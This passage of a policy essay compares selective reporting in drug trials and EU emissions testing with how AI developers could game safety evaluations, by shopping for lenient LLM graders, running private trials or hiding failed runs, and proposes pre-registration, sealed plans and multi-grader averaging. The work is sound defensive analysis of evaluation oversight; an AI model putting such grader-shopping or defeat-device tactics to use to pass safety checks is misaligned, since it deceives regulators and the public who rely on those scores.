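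When patients drop out, analysts can count only those still in the trial or carry forward each dropout's last score. Heres and colleagues cite a report that featured a significant result from the first method, although the second method had not produced one. In other trials, researchers set out to prove that a drug was no worse than its rival, and counted it as no worse if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect.

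Heres and colleagues call most of the problems subtle, see no attempt to mislead, and acknowledge that nobody can know whether a given choice changed a result without repeating the trial. Company trials were also often better run than independent ones, which tended to be small. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 studies, found that olanzapine outperformed risperidone and that risperidone outperformed quetiapine. Of the three claims in Heres and colleagues' title, only the last, that quetiapine beats olanzapine, contradicts the pooled evidence.

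The economist Oostrom ran a stronger test, comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against the same rivals, with and without the manufacturer's involvement. For example, Wyeth's Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

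Oostrom used the same standard outcomes throughout, so switching between outcomes should explain little of that gap. Measurable features of trial design, including dose, explained only about 4% of it, although the margin of error extended to nearly half. Unpublished trials seem to matter most. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, while the result made much less difference for other trials. This is more like an AI developer withholding a bad grading run than writing a generous rubric.

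### Registries

Sponsors can switch outcomes and hide trials when nobody else knows what they planned, so an obvious remedy is to make them publish the plan first. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators describe a trial's purpose, its patients, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The registry dates each entry and keeps earlier versions, so readers can see later changes.

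Medical journals gave investigators a stronger reason to register their trials. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if it had been registered before the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began on or after 1 July 2005, and those already under way had until that September to register. Careers in medical research depend on publishing in such journals, so the editors had considerable power over investigators even though no law required them to comply.

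In 2007, Congress added a requirement to report results. Investigators must register most drug trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report the outcomes within a year of finishing the main measurements.

Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. But she could not fully separate the effect of registration from that of other changes at the time, such as changing attitudes to openness.

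### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

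That perfect split makes the cause hard to identify, because anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall equally well. The change also came five years before the journals' rule, and 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so many of them probably registered when they were already well under way.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** A new drug is less likely to beat an effective rival than a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after).
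- **Less industry involvement.** Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results.
- **Fewer promising drugs.** They doubt this, because regulators had already approved all of the treatments for some use.
- **Better ordinary care.** Heart patients now do better whatever the trial gives them, so a new treatment has less to add. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this may have contributed.
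- **Closer supervision.** The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

A change in the type of outcome measured doesn't account for the fall in significant benefits either. About half of the earlier trials on their list had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing any illness. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. Among trials whose primary outcome was illness or death, 7 of the 14 earlier trials found a significant benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

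The secondary outcomes provide the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If all 12 had failed on the primary outcome and their investigators had been free to switch, 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a success, which is almost exactly the old rate. This shows that investigators before 2000 would have had plenty of opportunity to switch outcomes, though it doesn't prove that they did.

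There are other reasons why very large trials often find no significant benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials across medicine (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. That rate lies between Kaplan and Irvin's two figures, so neither is a reliable guide to what registration would do elsewhere.

### What registration leaves undone

A registry entry limits a sponsor only if someone compares it with the published report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the report disclosed the change. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undisclosed discrepancy.

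That 87% overstates the problem a little, because most of the discrepancies involved secondary outcomes. The reports correctly presented 76% of the 97 primary outcomes that investigators had specified. They presented only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes, and added 365 outcomes that were not labelled as new. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes favoured the treatment. They cite a 2015 review in which the typical study found a primary-outcome discrepancy in 31% of trials. Where researchers could check the effect on significance, switching favoured a significant result in about half the trials.

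The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, though the average report included five unplanned ones.

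The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better objection, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. They had learned this from experience, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". But the standard that Goldacre and colleagues applied already permits any change that the authors disclose and explain. Vague plans are harder to deal with. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

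Late registration also weakens the remedy. Investigators registered many of Kaplan and Irvin's older heart trials on ClinicalTrials.gov only after publishing the results, when the entry could no longer constrain anyone. US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls, which is far less serious because few trials have results by then.

Some sponsors register on time and then report nothing. Oostrom identified 163 antidepressant trials that entered the registry between 2006 and 2010 and met her criteria, but she had results for only 23% of them. She cites an estimate that fewer than half of investigators comply with the US reporting law, and as of 2020 the government had never fined anyone for breaking it. Even so, the registry lets outsiders count the missing trials, which nobody could do without it. In Milgrom's analysis of disclosure, a sceptical regulator needs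 that count.

### Readers who don't know the treatment

Registration settles what a trial will measure but not who will do the measuring, which matters a great deal in cancer research. Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or spreads or the patient dies. Someone has to judge from scans when the tumour has grown. In an open-label trial, the patient's doctors know which treatment the patient is receiving, and a doctor who hopes the new drug works may take longer to conclude that the tumour of a patient on it has grown.

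Blinded independent central review is meant to prevent this. Hospitals send their scans to outside readers who don't know which treatment each patient received, and those readers decide when the disease progressed. US and European regulators often ask for it. The concern is reasonable in general, since a systematic review cited in *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* found that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by 36% compared with assessors who didn't.

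In cancer trials, however, the bias is small on average. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)*, compared local doctors' readings with outside readers' in trials with more than 32,000 patients. They compared hazard ratios, meaning the rate of progression or death on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a lower figure is better for the drug. The outside readers' hazard ratios were 4.4% higher on average. If the local doctors' readings gave 0.70, the outside readers' would typically give 0.73. The gap was 6.2% in open-label trials and 1.4% in trials where the doctors didn't know the treatment either.

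*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap of about 5% for progression in trials from many sponsors, but no gap for response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink substantially.

Individual trials varied more than the averages suggest. In 17 of Lian and colleagues' 55 comparisons, the hazard ratio from the outside, central reading was more than 15% higher than the one from the local reading, and in 3 it was at least 15% lower. Of the 46 comparisons with a formal test of significance, 40 had the same result under both readings. Five succeeded only on the local reading and one only on the central reading. Roche submitted two of those five to regulators, who approved them.

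All the researchers on that study worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, and they recommend less use of central review, which is slow and expensive for companies like theirs. Their main finding agrees with Funada's independent one, so there is little reason to doubt it. But the local doctors in most of the Roche trials knew that outsiders would read the same scans. That may have made them more careful, which could partly explain why the gap between local and central readings was small.

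Selective reporting may also hide some of the bias. Among the trials in Funada and colleagues' sample that used both kinds of reader to assess progression, only 62% reported both results. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (Brown, Msaouel and colleagues, 2025) found that 50 of 237 late-stage trials didn't make clear who had read the scans or whether those readers knew which treatment patients had received. Trials that met their goal were more likely to make this clear.

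Central review is also biased, because hospitals often stop scanning a patient once the local doctor declares that the tumour has grown. An outside reviewer who disagrees then has no later scans to show when it actually did.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

The finding that local doctors show little bias offers only limited reassurance about developers who grade their own models, because a cancer trial usually compares two groups, and a reader's leniency largely cancels out if it applies to both. Suppose that tumours grow in 60 of 100 patients on the old drug and 40 of 100 on the new one. A lenient reader who misses a quarter of the cases reports 45 and 30, which is still a reduction of a third. But if a rule approved any drug with no more than 35 cases per 100, the same reader's leniency would get the new drug approved even though its true count is 40.

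AI thresholds usually set a fixed limit and have no comparison group. The closer medical equivalent is a trial in which everyone receives the new drug. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* reviewed such trials and found that local doctors reported significantly higher response rates than outside readers.

The parallel with unpublished scales is stronger. A developer can edit the criteria in a private rubric without anyone noticing, as a trial team can with its own scale. Each may also have a good reason to write a new rubric or scale.

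Drug trials differ from AI evaluations most in cost. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, and the antidepressant trials in Oostrom's data typically took four years from registration to publication. A sponsor that dislikes its result can't easily run the trial again. It can switch to another outcome at no cost, but only one that its investigators measured during the trial. If they didn't ask patients how they slept, the sponsor can't add that measure later. An AI developer can apply any grader to a model's stored answers, even a grader created after the model produced them, and have a new score within hours.

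Registration is easier to evade for AI evaluations than for drug trials. A drug trial needs hospitals and patients, so it's hard to run one secretly beforehand. An AI developer could run the whole test privately, find the grader that suits it, register that grader and then repeat the test for the record. Registering an AI evaluation would therefore require some safeguard against private test runs, which drug registries have mostly managed without.

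When grading takes little work, it is also easier for others to check the result. Goldacre and colleagues could spend seven hours on a trial and still not learn what a missing outcome would have shown, because only the investigators had the data. A regulator that can demand a model's stored answers wouldn't have that problem. Even Lian and colleagues, who want less central review, recommend that every trial keep its scans so that outsiders can read them later if doubts arise. They think the possibility of a later reading might be enough to restrain local doctors.

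## Registering an AI evaluation before it is run

To register an evaluation, a developer writes down how it will run and grade a test before it sees the results, and files that plan with someone who can vouch for the date. If the developer later reports a score from a different grader, anyone who compares the report with the plan can see the change. The plan has to be more detailed than a drug trial's, because naming an LLM judge settles very little about how the test will be graded. In a depression drug trial, by contrast, naming a published scale settles most of how depression will be measured.

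### What the plan has to fix

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adapts a standard registration form for researchers who use language models to label data. Besides the usual hypothesis and sample size, researchers enter the exact prompts and the decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how random each reply is. They also define what counts as a valid output and say what they will do if a provider retires the model. The registration for a safety test needs all of this information, along with the score required to pass.

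The rule for scoring unreadable outputs can change an evaluation's result. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks. In one setup, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies. Counting those replies as unsafe gave the model a safety score of 69.8%, and leaving them out gave 74.0%, so whether it met a 70% minimum would have depended on that choice. Unreadable verdicts are often much rarer. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of LLM judges, only 27 of 129,770 verdicts remained unreadable after a retry. Some judges can also return a verdict of "disputed". Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, calculate such judges' results twice, counting disputed answers first as safe and then as unsafe.

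The threshold needs a decision rule. Suppose the limit is 5% and the grader flags 45 of 1,000 answers. The model passes if the rule compares the limit with the measured rate of 4.5%, but fails if the rule requires 95% confidence that the underlying rate is below 5%, because the upper bound is about 5.7%. A developer that doesn't specify the rule in advance can choose whichever one the model passes.

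The developer must also state in the plan what it is counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of those 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

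Registering a small test doesn't make it informative. By Kaur's calculation, a model that answers one in every 1,000 questions harmfully would give no harmful answers on a 250-question test 78% of the time.

An entry for a harmful-response test might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model under test | Model M, version of 1 November, with the safeguards that users will get |
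| Questions | 1,000, which the regulator draws at random from its own bank after registration |
| Runs | Three, with one answer per question in each; the developer publishes all three rates |
| Grader | Judge J, version of 1 October; stop the test if the provider supplies another version |
| Rubric | Full text attached, including the evidence needed for a violation |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0 for the judge; one answer per request |
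| Unreadable verdicts | Repeat once with the same settings, then count the answer as harmful; void the test if more than 2% remain unreadable |
| Empty answers | Count as harmless and report the number |
| Decision rule | Pass if the average harmful-response rate over the three runs is 5% or less |
| Amendments | Until grading starts, with a date and a reason; after that, report results under both versions and let the original decide |
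| Earlier grading | Every grader the developer has already applied to this model for this kind of harm, with the scores |

Some researchers allow changes to a registered plan, and others don't. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts go into one file, which the researchers do not edit even if they later find a flaw. The plan for *Agreement Without Alignment* could change, but the paper lists each change with its date and the state of the experiment at the time. The second approach suits a regulator better, since it shouldn't have to judge a model's safety by a plan with an obvious mistake, and the record shows whether the developer knew the score when it asked for the change.

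### Existing proposals

Several recent proposals cover parts of this entry, but all of them are voluntary.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help people misuse chemical or biological agents. At a minimum, a developer must state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. On a literal reading, a developer that registered nothing could earn full credit by saying so.

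The standard also has developers describe the grader only in the final report, when they already know the score. In one sample passage, a fictional company has agreed in advance that certain results would put its model in a higher risk category, including at least 40% of attacks getting past the safeguards. Unless the company had also registered how to judge whether an attack succeeded, it could change that percentage by changing the grader.

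*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that combines test results from many sources. The paper's framework includes registration, but the database collects only what developers and researchers normally publish, so it leaves plans and pilot runs to separate registries. Evaluators may leave fields blank, and 96.5% of the results lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Most published scores therefore lack details that a registration would have required before the test began.

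Kaur recommends that developers register the categories of harm, the rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. The grader isn't on the list, although Kaur points out elsewhere that a stricter judge gives the same model a higher harm rate. Developers would also register rather late, just before deciding whether to deploy a model, when they may have already seen several scores.

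ASSERT, the Microsoft project, is the closest to a ready-made registration form. Its users record the judge, the rubric, the test design and the evidence bar in a file, which the software uses to run the test. A developer could deposit this file as its registration after adding a pass mark and an amendment rule. But the developer could run ten such files as easily as one, and Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that editing a specification "relocates" the evaluator's freedom without removing it.

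### Registration in practice

Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) write in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues don't require it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, held small workshops on registered studies in 2020 and 2021.

There is little sign that developers or government institutes do better. STREAM gives an example of a company sharing its criteria with the British and American government institutes, but the company is fictional. Kaur credits METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic with building better infrastructure for testing, but doesn't describe any of them registering a grader.

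Gringras's own study shows what registration can achieve. He registered it on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before collecting data. He then discovered that one set of questions, meant to test sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), tested factual knowledge about AI instead. He replaced the questions in a dated addendum and kept the originals as a comparison.

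The grader also changed. The registered plan specified an LLM judge for deciding whether a model had refused, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword detector, which agreed poorly with the judge (kappa 0.35). The current version uses the registered judge, and Gringras reports that the detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Registration didn't prevent the switch, but it made clear which grader's results should count.

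### Private trial runs

A developer could fill in almost every line of the example entry honestly and still shop for a grader, by trying several in private and registering the most lenient one.

How well registration works depends on why the graders disagree. In the earlier hypothetical example, the model has a true rate of 12%, the limit is 10%, and the graders' errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Suppose the developer tries five graders in private and registers the one that gives the lowest score. If the errors come entirely from lasting differences in how the graders read answers, that grader will be just as lenient in the official test, and the model will pass 84% of the time, the same as without registration. If the errors depend entirely on which questions are asked, using new questions removes the advantage, and the chance of passing falls to 31%. With an equal mix of the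 two, it is about 54%.

Releasing the questions only after registration stops the developer from finding a grader that happens to misread particular answers, but the developer can still use any similar set of questions to learn which graders are generally lenient.

A regulator that holds the questions can also log every official attempt. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) has a strict version of this rule for claims that AI research agents have found something new. Every audit uses up part of a fixed error budget once it starts, even if it is never finished. Suppose a regulator accepts a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model and allows five attempts. Each attempt could then have at most a 1% chance of passing an unsafe model, and a run that the developer abandoned because it was going badly would still count as an attempt. But the log would cover only the regulator's test, not trials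 that developers run privately.

To reach those, a rule would have to make developers disclose their earlier grading, as in the last line of the example entry. The duty needs a limit, because engineers grade answers constantly while they build a model, and a list of every run would be useless. A list of every grader applied to the finished model for the harm in question would be much shorter and would let the regulator see how many scores exist. The developer could still leave out embarrassing scores. If it used another company's model as a judge, that company would have billing records, but if it used its own model, the only evidence would be in its own systems.

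Penalties would have to be large to make up for that. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. If a regulator discovered one omission in ten, the expected fine for hiding a grader would be at most $100,000, far less than the cost of delaying a major model. Cancelling the pass would probably deter developers more, since they would lose what they had cheated to get.

Thomas and colleagues propose registering a grader that hasn't been released yet. A researcher settles the prompts and settings, lists which future models would qualify, and runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration, so nobody can have tried the procedure on that model beforehand.

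Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 scientific reviews from 2020, when there should have been almost none. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day was lower in calories about half the time. The researchers applied 11 combinations of prompts and settings to 20 models. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

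About a quarter of the false findings therefore survived in each task. For the diaries, 24% of all valid combinations produced a false finding, which is barely below the survival rate, so searching beforehand for a combination that gave a false finding offered almost no advantage. For the reviews, only 12% did, so searching still offered an advantage. Waiting for a newer model without registering wouldn't prevent false findings, because four of the six models released after the team's own registration still produced one under at least one combination.

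The wait is short because the median gap between releases is about ten days. But the method would need some changes for safety tests. A leading developer has unreleased models and could rehearse on them, so the list of eligible judges would have to exclude those models. A new judge would also have unknown error rates, so people would have to check a sample of its verdicts. The false findings in the experiment were often shifts of only a few points. A rubric under which the judge flags only unambiguous evidence will probably be lenient whichever model applies it, so the regulator would still have to read the rubric.

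A developer might also register many plans in private and reveal only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted, a registration site, blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after an embargo. A regulator could apply both rules more easily than a public website because it knows who the developers are.

### Retired graders, surprises and leaks

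Providers update and retire models, so a registered judge may disappear before the test. In the physics study, the software compares the model's version with the registered one after every request and stops if they differ. Such checks can catch substitutions. Gringras had to discard 2,000 records because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered requests meant for Gemini 3 Pro. When the provider announces a judge's retirement in advance, the developer can run the old judge and its successor on the same stored answers and report both rates. If the judge's weights are downloadable, the regulator can avoid the problem by keeping a copy.

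A fixed plan need not discourage people from investigating surprises, because registration needs to bind only the score that decides whether the model passes. Researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. One of Gringras's main findings came about this way. He had registered a study of how the software around a model affects its safety. The results made him suspect that the format of the questions mattered more, so he designed another experiment, froze the design before running it and described it as exploratory. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. A regulator should also make clear that passing the registered test doesn't entitle a developer to ignore a danger it finds by other means.

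The developer wrote the plan, so publishing it wouldn't give the developer new information, though critics may also object that it would help developers train their models to satisfy the grader. Withholding the questions protects the test, as does running it soon after registration on a version of the model that the developer can no longer change.

A developer may have good reasons to keep its plan confidential. A rubric for grading answers about biological weapons might reveal which details matter most, and a company may not want competitors to read its internal tests. In those cases, the developer can deposit the plan with the regulator under seal. The regulator records the date, either leaves the plan unread or limits access to a few staff, and opens it when the results arrive. STREAM already accepts a credible third party in place of a public statement.

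The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. *Agreement Without Alignment* sealed its rubrics, judge settings and sample this way. A hash proves that a plan hasn't changed since the developer published the hash, but a developer could prepare ten plans, publish ten hashes under different names and later reveal only one. A regulator that holds all the deposits can count them, but the public then has to trust the regulator to compare each plan with the final report. Medical journals often failed to make that comparison with trial registries, so publishing the sealed plans once they are no longer sensitive would help.

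### Reporting a range instead

A developer could skip registration, apply several graders and report every score. Readers could then see how much the choice of grader matters, which registration doesn't show them. Gringras, for example, tested a setup in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. If he had reported only his main analysis, readers would have learned that the setup lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, but not that 74% of the 384 combinations of analytical choices he tried showed a significant improvement.

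It is also cheap. The 129,770 verdicts in *Agreement Without Alignment* came from five judges and cost $237 in total.

Fogliato and colleagues favour testing reasonable alternatives, and suggest that a difference between two systems shouldn't be decisive if it is smaller than the shift those alternatives cause. But they warn that the resulting range is only as informative as the alternatives it includes. Thomas and colleagues go further and consider the method an inadequate safeguard, because a researcher who chooses which checks to report can still be selective. A developer with scores of 6%, 7%, 8%, 14% and 19% could publish only the first three and appear both safe and thorough.

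| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registering one grader | Switching graders after the official score | Choosing a grader known to be lenient, from its reputation or from private trials |
| Reporting a range without registration | Presenting one score as if the grader didn't matter | Leaving out the harsh graders |
| Registering several graders and reporting them all | Dropping a harsh grader after the official score | Choosing a set in which every grader is lenient |

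The third method still needs a rule for turning several scores into one decision. Requiring a model to pass under every grader lets one unreasonable grader block a safe model, while requiring it to pass under only one has the same effect as letting the developer choose the most favorable score. An average is a reasonable compromise when the graders' errors differ. In the invented case, an unsafe model with a true rate of 12% passes 31% of the time with one registered grader and 13% of the time with the average of five, if their errors are independent. A safe model with a true rate of 8% passes 87% of the time with the average, up from 69% with one grader. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the unsafe model passes 26% of the time, so most of the improvement disappears. Averaging also won't correct the error if all five graders miss the same harmful answers.

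## What emissions testing shows about fixed tests and chosen laboratories

Instead of leaving the test plan to developers, a regulator can write the test itself and make everyone take it. Car regulators have done this for decades. European law specifies how a laboratory must run an emissions test and how much pollution a car may emit. Instruments measure emissions in grams per kilometre, so nobody has to interpret the result.

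Even so, carmakers found several ways to score better than their cars deserved. Many tuned their cars to the test without breaking its rules, Volkswagen wrote software to cheat, and every carmaker in Europe could choose who tested its cars. Regulators needed a different remedy for each of these, though people often treat them as one problem because the Volkswagen scandal of 2015 drew attention to all three at once.

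### How a car model gets approved

Before selling a new model in the European Union, a carmaker needs a type approval, a certificate that a prototype meets the rules on safety and emissions. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), a national type-approval authority signs the certificate, and a testing body it has accredited, called a technical service, carries out the tests. Each member state has its own authority, and an approval from any of them is valid throughout the EU.

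According to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), tests often took place in the carmaker's own laboratory, with a technical service supervising. The carmaker usually chose and paid the technical service. The authority could object to the choice but seldom did.

American carmakers also run most of the approval tests themselves, but one federal agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), issues the federal certificate and repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. The carmakers' fees go to the US Treasury, and Congress sets the agency's budget. The EPA also tests cars from the production line and borrows others from private owners to check whether their emissions stay low after years of driving. In Europe, most tests of cars in use took place in carmakers' laboratories and only repeated the approval test.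 Some countries had tested no cars in use.

### Learning a fixed test

Until 2017, European laboratories used the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. The car stood on rollers, and a driver followed a set pattern of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) describes the test as 20 minutes in a warm laboratory. Because the conditions were fixed, regulators could repeat a result and compare cars, but carmakers also knew exactly what to prepare for.

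Carmakers had some influence over the results through the test's set-up. The rollers have to imitate the resistance a car meets on the road from air and tyres, and the carmaker supplied the resistance figures. Independent laboratories got higher values when they measured the resistance themselves. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, cite an estimate that these figures account for more than a third of the gap between official and real emissions. They also cite a study that attributes more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory test. The two estimates may overlap, so they can't simply be added. The test was also run with the air conditioning off, and it overstated the benefit of systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still.

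Tietge and most of his co-authors work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group. They compared official figures with fuel records for 1.3 million cars in eight countries, from sources such as drivers' online logs, company fuel cards and magazine road tests. In 2001, cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test. By 2017, the gap was 39%. Over that period, the official average for new cars fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while the estimated average on the road fell only from 182 to 163.

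The timing suggests that carmakers were responding to the rules. Official emissions fell by about 1% a year before the EU introduced binding targets in 2009, and by about 3% a year afterwards. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, which is when engineers have the best opportunity to tune it for the test. It stopped growing after 2015, when carmakers had met one target and the next was years away. Tietge and colleagues offer other possible reasons for the pause, including falling diesel sales and closer scrutiny after the Volkswagen scandal.

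The gap between official and real-world fuel use cost the average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. It also penalised carmakers that reported realistic figures, because they had to spend more to meet the same target. In the United States, where officials had long tested cars in actual use, the gap grew much less, according to Tietge in Brave New Europe's *ICCT*.

A more demanding laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that the group's researchers predicted the new procedure would cut the gap roughly in half, but warned that new loopholes could let it grow again.

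Among drivers who log their fuel on the German website Spritmonitor, the gap between real-world and official fuel consumption was 37% for cars built in 2017. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) put it at 11% to 12% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023. The paper also used a better source, the fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021. The meters showed a larger gap, which grew from 18% to 19% over the same years.

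Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or fuel, did far worse. Their real emissions were about five times the official figure in 2023, and the gap had grown by half in two years. The gap comes from the formula behind the official figure, not from the instruments. The formula assumes that owners drive on battery power much more of the time than they do. Plug-in hybrids made up 9% of new cars in Europe in 2025, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026).

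The new procedure made official figures more realistic, but the reductions they showed mostly did not happen on the road. Excluding fully electric cars, the official average fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that on-road emissions fell by 1%.

Díaz and colleagues propose using the meters to correct the targets. If a carmaker's gap grew, the regulator would lower that carmaker's target in proportion, so exploiting the test would gain it nothing. This resembles the Rogan–Gladen correction for a grader's errors, and the regulator would not have to find and close each loophole. EU law already requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to assess such a mechanism, which would start in 2030. The researchers think the data would allow it to start in 2027.

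### Software that recognised the test

Cars must also stay under a limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that harm people's health and that diesel engines produce in large quantities. On 18 September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing a software defeat device that recognised laboratory tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the same cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted putting the software in 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide. About 590,000 of them were sold in the United States, according to European Sources Online.

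Outside researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. They weren't looking for fraud. Two Volkswagens that had met the limit in the laboratory emitted many times that limit on the road, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied. The BMW's result made it hard to blame the instruments or to argue that no diesel could meet the limit in traffic. After the team published its findings in 2014, the EPA and California's air regulator questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted using the software.

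European regulators had plenty of warning. American authorities had found defeat devices in cars in 1995 and in heavy vehicles in 1998. The Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2005 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2013, the Commission's research centre discussed defeat devices as a possible reason for the gap, and officials described the data from one car as "a clear case of hard cycle beating". Yet the European Parliament found that no authority in the EU had searched for a defeat device before September 2015. For approval, they had run only the standard test, which defeat devices are designed to pass.

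Officials generally blamed the gap between laboratory and road emissions on an unrealistic test and on carmakers' tuning. Because a large gap was familiar, the Part caused by fraud was harder to notice. AI regulators could make the same mistake. Once they are used to graders disagreeing, they may mistake an unusually low harmful-response rate for ordinary variation, even when the developer searched for a grader that would produce it.

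It can also be hard to tell tuning from cheating. Some carmakers weakened the emissions controls whenever the air was colder or warmer than in the laboratory, or once the engine had run for about as long as the test lasts. They said this protected the engine, which the law accepts as grounds for an exception. The European Parliament considered the temperature settings rarely justifiable. When the French government had 52 diesel vehicles tested, only 4 met their limit outside the laboratory, according to the ICCT's reading of the first results.

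The main remedy was a compulsory road test with portable instruments, which applied to new models from September 2017. Traffic and weather vary, so software can't easily recognise the test. But experts told the inquiry that a car might still detect the pressure of the measuring equipment on its exhaust, or an open boot. The auditors warn that carmakers could also tune their cars to the range of conditions the road test allows.

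Regulators made the road test lenient. The limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but a new model could at first emit 168 on the road. Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, which justifies some allowance, but the European Parliament found that carmakers and national governments had pushed the allowance well beyond what this imprecision justified. Still, the European Court of Auditors reports that the road test significantly reduced diesel cars' emissions. The laboratory test had a stricter limit but was more predictable, and it had not achieved this.

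### Choosing who runs the test

European carmakers' freedom to choose an authority and a technical service is the closest equivalent to evaluator shopping. The rules were the same everywhere, but national authorities interpreted them differently. In principle, a carmaker could choose the authority and technical service with the most flexible interpretation and the lowest fees. Many chose for other reasons, such as location, language or how quickly an authority handled applications, and choosing an authority because it is nearby isn't shopping.

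Official records would have been a poor guide to how often carmakers shopped around for an approval authority. An authority that rejected a model had to inform the other countries, but formal rejections were very rare because a carmaker that expected one would withdraw its application. Countries disagreed about whether the carmaker could then apply elsewhere, and some asked only for a written declaration that no other authority had rejected the model. An AI rule that made developers report failed evaluations would have the same weakness if they could abandon an evaluation when they expected to fail it.

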